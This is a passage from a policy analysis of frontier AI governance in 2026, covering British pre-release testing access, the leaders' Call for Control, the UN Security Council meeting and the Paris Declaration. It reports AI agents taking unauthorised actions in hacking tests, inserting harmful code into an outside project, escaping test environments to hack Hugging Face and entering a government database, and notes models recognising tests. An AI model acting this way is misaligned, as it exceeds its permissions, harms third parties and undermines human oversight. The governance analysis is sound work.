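| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House reportedly asked OpenAI to withhold them; OpenAI did not comment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, to vetted organisations | Not known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Tested by 1 December, but not known whether before release |

The testing of GPT-6 Astra does not fit easily with the official's claim that a policy covers every new frontier model. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that the institute tested the model before its public release, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. The claim could still be true if American agencies had finished with Astra first, since the White House asked for priority rather than a permanent ban. Neither government has published the dates that would settle the question.

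Anthropic may also have withheld its model from the institute, which did receive OpenAI's, because of what happened in the institute's hacking tests in July. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project outside the test. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside hacking tests, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). However, Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government, not the incident, and the official's explanation to Politico did not concern the safety of British tests.

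The American reason has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives whoever has it first an advantage, and a government will naturally want to repair its own systems before more people get it. But the institute, unlike an ordinary customer, had handled earlier unreleased models in confidence and had been the first to show how far Mythos Preview could get in a simulated attack. Keeping the model from such a tester did little to protect American networks and meant losing a second opinion on the model.

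On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the British early access. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. By then the British government was preparing to call for international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

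The dispute is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from one newspaper report to the other. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, the institute had lacked access to at least one important model for 40 days. It is also unclear how fully access was restored. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of both models with their hacking safeguards off, which suggests that OpenAI was cooperating again, but the summary does not date the tests. There is no known public statement on whether Anthropic shared Mythos 5.2, or Google its Gemini 4 models, before release.

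### A 30-day review before a fixed launch

The reports of the reversal do not make clear whether American agencies still test first. The order matters because companies often set a launch date in advance.

Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model ready for outside testers on Monday 1 February 2027 and plans to launch it on 15 March. If American and British testers start together, each has 42 days, including 30 working days. If the Americans go first and take a full 30 days, they finish on 2 March, leaving the British 12 days, including eight working days.

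The loss is greater if the developer needs time to act on the findings. If it needs the last ten days before launch to repair a weak safeguard and check the repair, for example, testers must report any problem by the end of 4 March. That gives the British 32 days to find it if they start with the Americans, but only two if they wait for the Americans to finish. If the model is ready only four weeks before launch, a full American review leaves the British no time to test it.

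Two days would barely cover the trial runs that testers do before a full test, and current models need much longer tests than 2024 models did.

The developer could postpone the launch, but a company in a close race has strong reasons not to. American reviewers could also finish early, because 30 days is a maximum. It would be better if the two governments tested at the same time and compared results, as they did in 2024. The White House would have to accept that British testers might learn of a flaw before every American network was protected against it. It could reduce that risk by asking the testers to keep their findings secret for a few weeks.

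### What Britain could do without access

By the end of September, the institute's staff, funding and software had changed little since August. It could still test released models and download Chinese open-weight ones. But its access to closed models before launch depended on goodwill, and the White House could end that access without a law or even a public announcement.

Labour's postponed bill on testing agreements would have solved only part of the problem. Such laws usually apply to foreign companies through the products they sell in the country, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The EU's AI Office, with far greater powers, would have had the same difficulty. Even with a law, a company forced to choose between the British and American governments would probably have sided with the American one, which had made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June.

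Britain's position would be stronger if it had frontier developers of its own. The reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Washington could make the same request of Google, the American parent company of London-based Google DeepMind.

The United States also had something to lose, because its own center had no permanent director, while the British institute was much better funded and had years of experience with American models. American developers also benefit when British testers find weaknesses. These benefits may help explain why the White House gave way so quickly, though no official has publicly given a reason. Britain can cite them in Washington, but the White House can still make the same request before the next release.

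## Autumn 2026: calls for common rules and new alliances

On 21 September 2026, while the British institute still did not have Anthropic's newest model, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal for tighter control of frontier AI. Over the next two months, mid-sized powers signed several more agreements on testing and sharing information. None of these agreements is a treaty, and the countries that signed them develop few of the strongest models.

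The appeal began with personal contacts between leaders. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) recount in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask for his support, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on a French archipelago off Newfoundland. Støre wrote the appeal with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Canada had already made agreements with both Nordic countries. The Norwegian government (2026) published a joint statement in March in which ministers promised to explore working together on frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle", and the AI Governance Tracker lists a similar Canadian-Finnish statement from April.

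### What the leaders asked for

The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round test safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
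2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

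The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing but did not ask governments to pass laws. However, a test is mandatory only if someone can punish a company for skipping it. A developer could argue that its internal rules already require testing, so the wording may change little outside the EU. Within the EU, the AI Act already obliges developers to evaluate the riskiest models.

The proposed institution would be the biggest change, but the leaders worded that request very cautiously. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a body that would "verify compliance". The leaders' phrase, "enable verification", is weaker and could mean a body that only develops methods for governments to use themselves. Carney has proposed a similar institution, a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

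The leaders also chose thresholds based on what a model can do, whereas European and South Korean law start from computing power. A company can count the operations during a training run, but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do. For example, if the threshold had been finishing the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, states would have met in April 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview. Three more closed models had passed that threshold by July. An institution that took months to organise a meeting would therefore have had little effect on the first models to pass the threshold.

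### Counting the signatories

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official text lists 22 people. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 represent 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc reported 21 countries and the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice. The Call remains open to other leaders, so a late signature could also explain the difference.

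Five of the Network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States did not. The other 16 signatories are countries outside the Network. Eight of them belong to the EU, which the Commission represents in the Network, and the other eight are Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories are a more varied group than the Network, but they do not include its two most experienced testers, the British institute and the American center.

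The French and British absences are surprising. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline, since Macron had been closely involved in the discussions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. Both governments had their own plans, which may be why neither joined a Nordic plan.

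China's absence is harder to interpret. Two days later its ambassador supported shared global governance at the UN, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), so China does not object to international rules in principle. It may not want outside evaluators to inspect its companies' models, or it may prefer to work through the organisation it founded in Shanghai in July. A country can belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan does.

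### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the Call, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry available to people who could use it for harm. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

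Four experts and company leaders spoke to the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they wanted:

- Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share new threats.
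- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check what models can do and whether others are keeping their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into in July, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the records of every step an agent has taken.

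All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Bengio proposed the strictest control on releases, a licensing system for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A licence would let an authority refuse a release, while the standards that Altman and Amodei described could leave the decision with the company. Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe, but he did not say who should judge the evidence.

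The executives' support is useful evidence that common standards are workable, though their companies also stand to gain. One international standard would be cheaper for them than dozens of national ones, and would apply to their competitors. Altman presented common rules as a matter of democracy, arguing in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Delangue, by contrast, thought the greatest danger was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries, and wanted more open-source AI to spread it more widely. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so he also had an interest in the policy he recommended.

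President Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly, and the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Kratsios added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband disagreed, telling the Council that the companies were right when they said they could not prevent a disaster by themselves.

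The UN Security Council could in principle do more than any voluntary group of countries, because its resolutions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot impose controls on either of them.

### The two scientific assessments and the Global Dialogue

Governments that want common rules also need to agree on the evidence. Two international groups of scientists assess that evidence for them, and Bengio helps lead both.

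The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Britain, as the host, chose Bengio to chair it, and he assembled the writers. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not control the text. The writers summarise research on general-purpose AI and its risks without recommending particular policies. In the 2026 edition, they warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem for the Call's request for mandatory testing.

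The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appoints its 40 members from the secretary-general's recommendations, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The panel's annual report covers both the opportunities and the risks of AI, and must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bengio's call for licences at the Security Council therefore went further than either group can go in its reports.

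The panel also publishes shorter briefs. One, released as the General Assembly opened, described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. It reached governments about two months after the incident, much sooner than an annual report might have. The UN panel has a better claim to speak to every country, since all of them had a say in creating it. But agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation because their leadership overlaps.

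The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue can help governments compare policies but cannot pass binding rules. Both the Dialogue and the panel cover only non-military uses of AI.

UN secretary-general António Guterres wants governments to use the panel and the Dialogue to reach practical agreements. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also asked them to work towards an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He pointed out that people trust aviation, medicine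 and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account. Regulators in those industries have legal powers that the panel and the Dialogue lack. He again asked governments to negotiate a separate, legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

### Canada, Britain and Norway

Meanwhile, mid-sized powers were making smaller arrangements. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, held a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September, three days before the Call. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) states only that its purpose is to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety.

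Britain and Canada announced their renewed partnership on 13 October, two days after the first report that Washington had dropped its objection to British testing. It builds on a 2024 agreement between their AI institutes and covers three areas:

- Standards: developing compatible standards for AI security and choosing priorities for future international ones.
- Information: sharing more about AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate, and exchanging lessons on how to make society more resilient.
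- Technical work: regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and testing methods, and possibly staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The two institutes have complementary skills, as Canada is strong in AI research and the British institute has far more experience of testing unreleased models. Coordinated evaluations would be the most useful part of the partnership, but the governments promised only to explore them. The partnership also does not give Britain and Canada a way of working without the United States, which belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with them, Australia and New Zealand. Intelligence channels of that kind may therefore not suit findings that the other members want to keep from Washington.

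Norway followed in November. On 9 November Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported that Norway would make frontier AI safety its main subject when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Three days later Norway signed a statement with Britain under which the British institute and AI Norway, its counterpart in the agreement, would share good practice on security and testing. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies would also take part. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations. It also covers computing infrastructure and defence, so safety was only one of the reasons for the agreement.

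### The Paris Declaration

France brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting text, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. The French presidency refers to the same initiative as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of the nine had already signed the Call for Control, so 24 countries have signed at least one of the two texts. The table shows which of the texts each Network member has signed, based on the Call's launch list.

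| Network member | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Among the companies that signed, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American, while Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia are European or Canadian. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

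The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of test methods and results. They also recognised that the Network could make results easier to compare. In their first joint exercise, the Network's members had found that differences in software and settings changed a model's score.

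Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That goes beyond most duties in the EU's AI Act, which may not cover unreleased models. However, the promise excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded. The companies acknowledged the related danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's safeguards, but gave no method for preventing it.

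The declaration is weaker than the Call on testing. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. That wording would not have given the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The signatories also agreed to look into whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports "would help", although Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue had all told the Security Council that better reporting was needed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The complaint is fair, because the text contains no deadlines or penalties.

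Governments promised confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is the one promise they can keep without any developer's help. A British or French channel would be most useful to people working in those countries, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London, and less useful to an engineer in California.

### What the coalition controls

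The 24 countries and the EU have customers, testers and some important suppliers. The EU's AI Office can already demand information from developers and fine them. The British and Singaporean institutes have the skills to test models. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Dutch government could in theory restrict sales of those machines to put pressure on chipmakers, and through them on AI developers. It has restricted exports to China, partly under American pressure, but neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration mentions chips.

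The coalition has far less computing power. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. On those figures, the United States has more than seven times as much as every country other than China combined. The forum argued that mid-sized powers could still develop competitive frontier models if they pooled their computers, data and researchers. It pointed to more than €20 billion of planned European computing centres. Such a project would also require governments to agree on who pays, where the computers go and who may use the model. Until it exists, the coalition has to test and regulate models developed in other countries.

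It also has no secure right to use those models. In June, American export controls made Anthropic switch off its two newest models, which showed that Washington could cut off foreign users within days. The European AI Forum, an industry group, concluded that countries without their own AI "will be controlled by it". The group had reason to put the point strongly, since it wants more investment in European companies.

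### What it could do without Washington or Beijing

Members can begin with information they already have. Australia did not need American permission to disclose that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its databases. If each member reported such cases to the others in a common format, the group could spot patterns that no single country would notice. Members could also share the testing of Chinese open-weight models and train testers for countries that have none. This work would cost little compared with building a frontier model.

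Members could make a more powerful shared rule that no company may sell a new frontier model to their citizens until one of their institutes has tested it. Most developers would probably accept a short test to keep so many customers. But if the White House insisted on reviewing each model first, people in those countries would get new models later than Americans. The rule also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI models came out of a test environment.

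The best argument for going ahead is that the coalition can start without every country, because rules can spread once enough customers support them. A group led by Canada took a similar approach with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but most other countries did, and many destroyed their stockpiles. Governments could also have tests and reporting rules ready in case a serious accident changes opinion in Washington or Beijing. The leading American developers have already asked for common standards, so the coalition would have some support inside the United States.

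The strongest objection is that countries in the landmine treaty had mines of their own to give up, while most countries in this coalition have no frontier models to restrain. A closer comparison may be the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Without American or Chinese cooperation, an institution could publish a threshold but often could not tell whether a model had crossed it, because the evidence would be inside companies that answer to other governments. Kratsios's offer to share the benefits of AI also gives allies a reason not to press too hard, since a country that restricts American models may fear losing access to them.

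The argument for going ahead is stronger for reporting incidents, testing published models and setting conditions on sales than for creating an institution to verify what happens before release. Such an institution could not work without the cooperation of the countries where companies train the models.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain hopes to bring both powers into the discussion in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India. Burnham promised the General Assembly that he would put AI at the heart of the presidency. Miliband said that Britain would seek a single set of global standards to ensure that AI development is safe.

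Only five of the 20 countries that signed the Call at its launch are full members of the G20: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The EU is a member too. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus, so the United States could block any mention of an international institution or mandatory tests. Britain would have to choose between a weak text that everyone accepts and a stronger one that only some countries sign.

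The narrow agreements Amodei suggested would suit the G20 better than a full set of standards. Incident reporting looks like the easiest place to start. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for it, and the companies that signed in Paris have said they see value in sharing such reports. A British proposal could extend that channel to other countries, with a common definition of an incident. It would not require any company to delay a release, and the Trump administration has rejected constraints of that kind.
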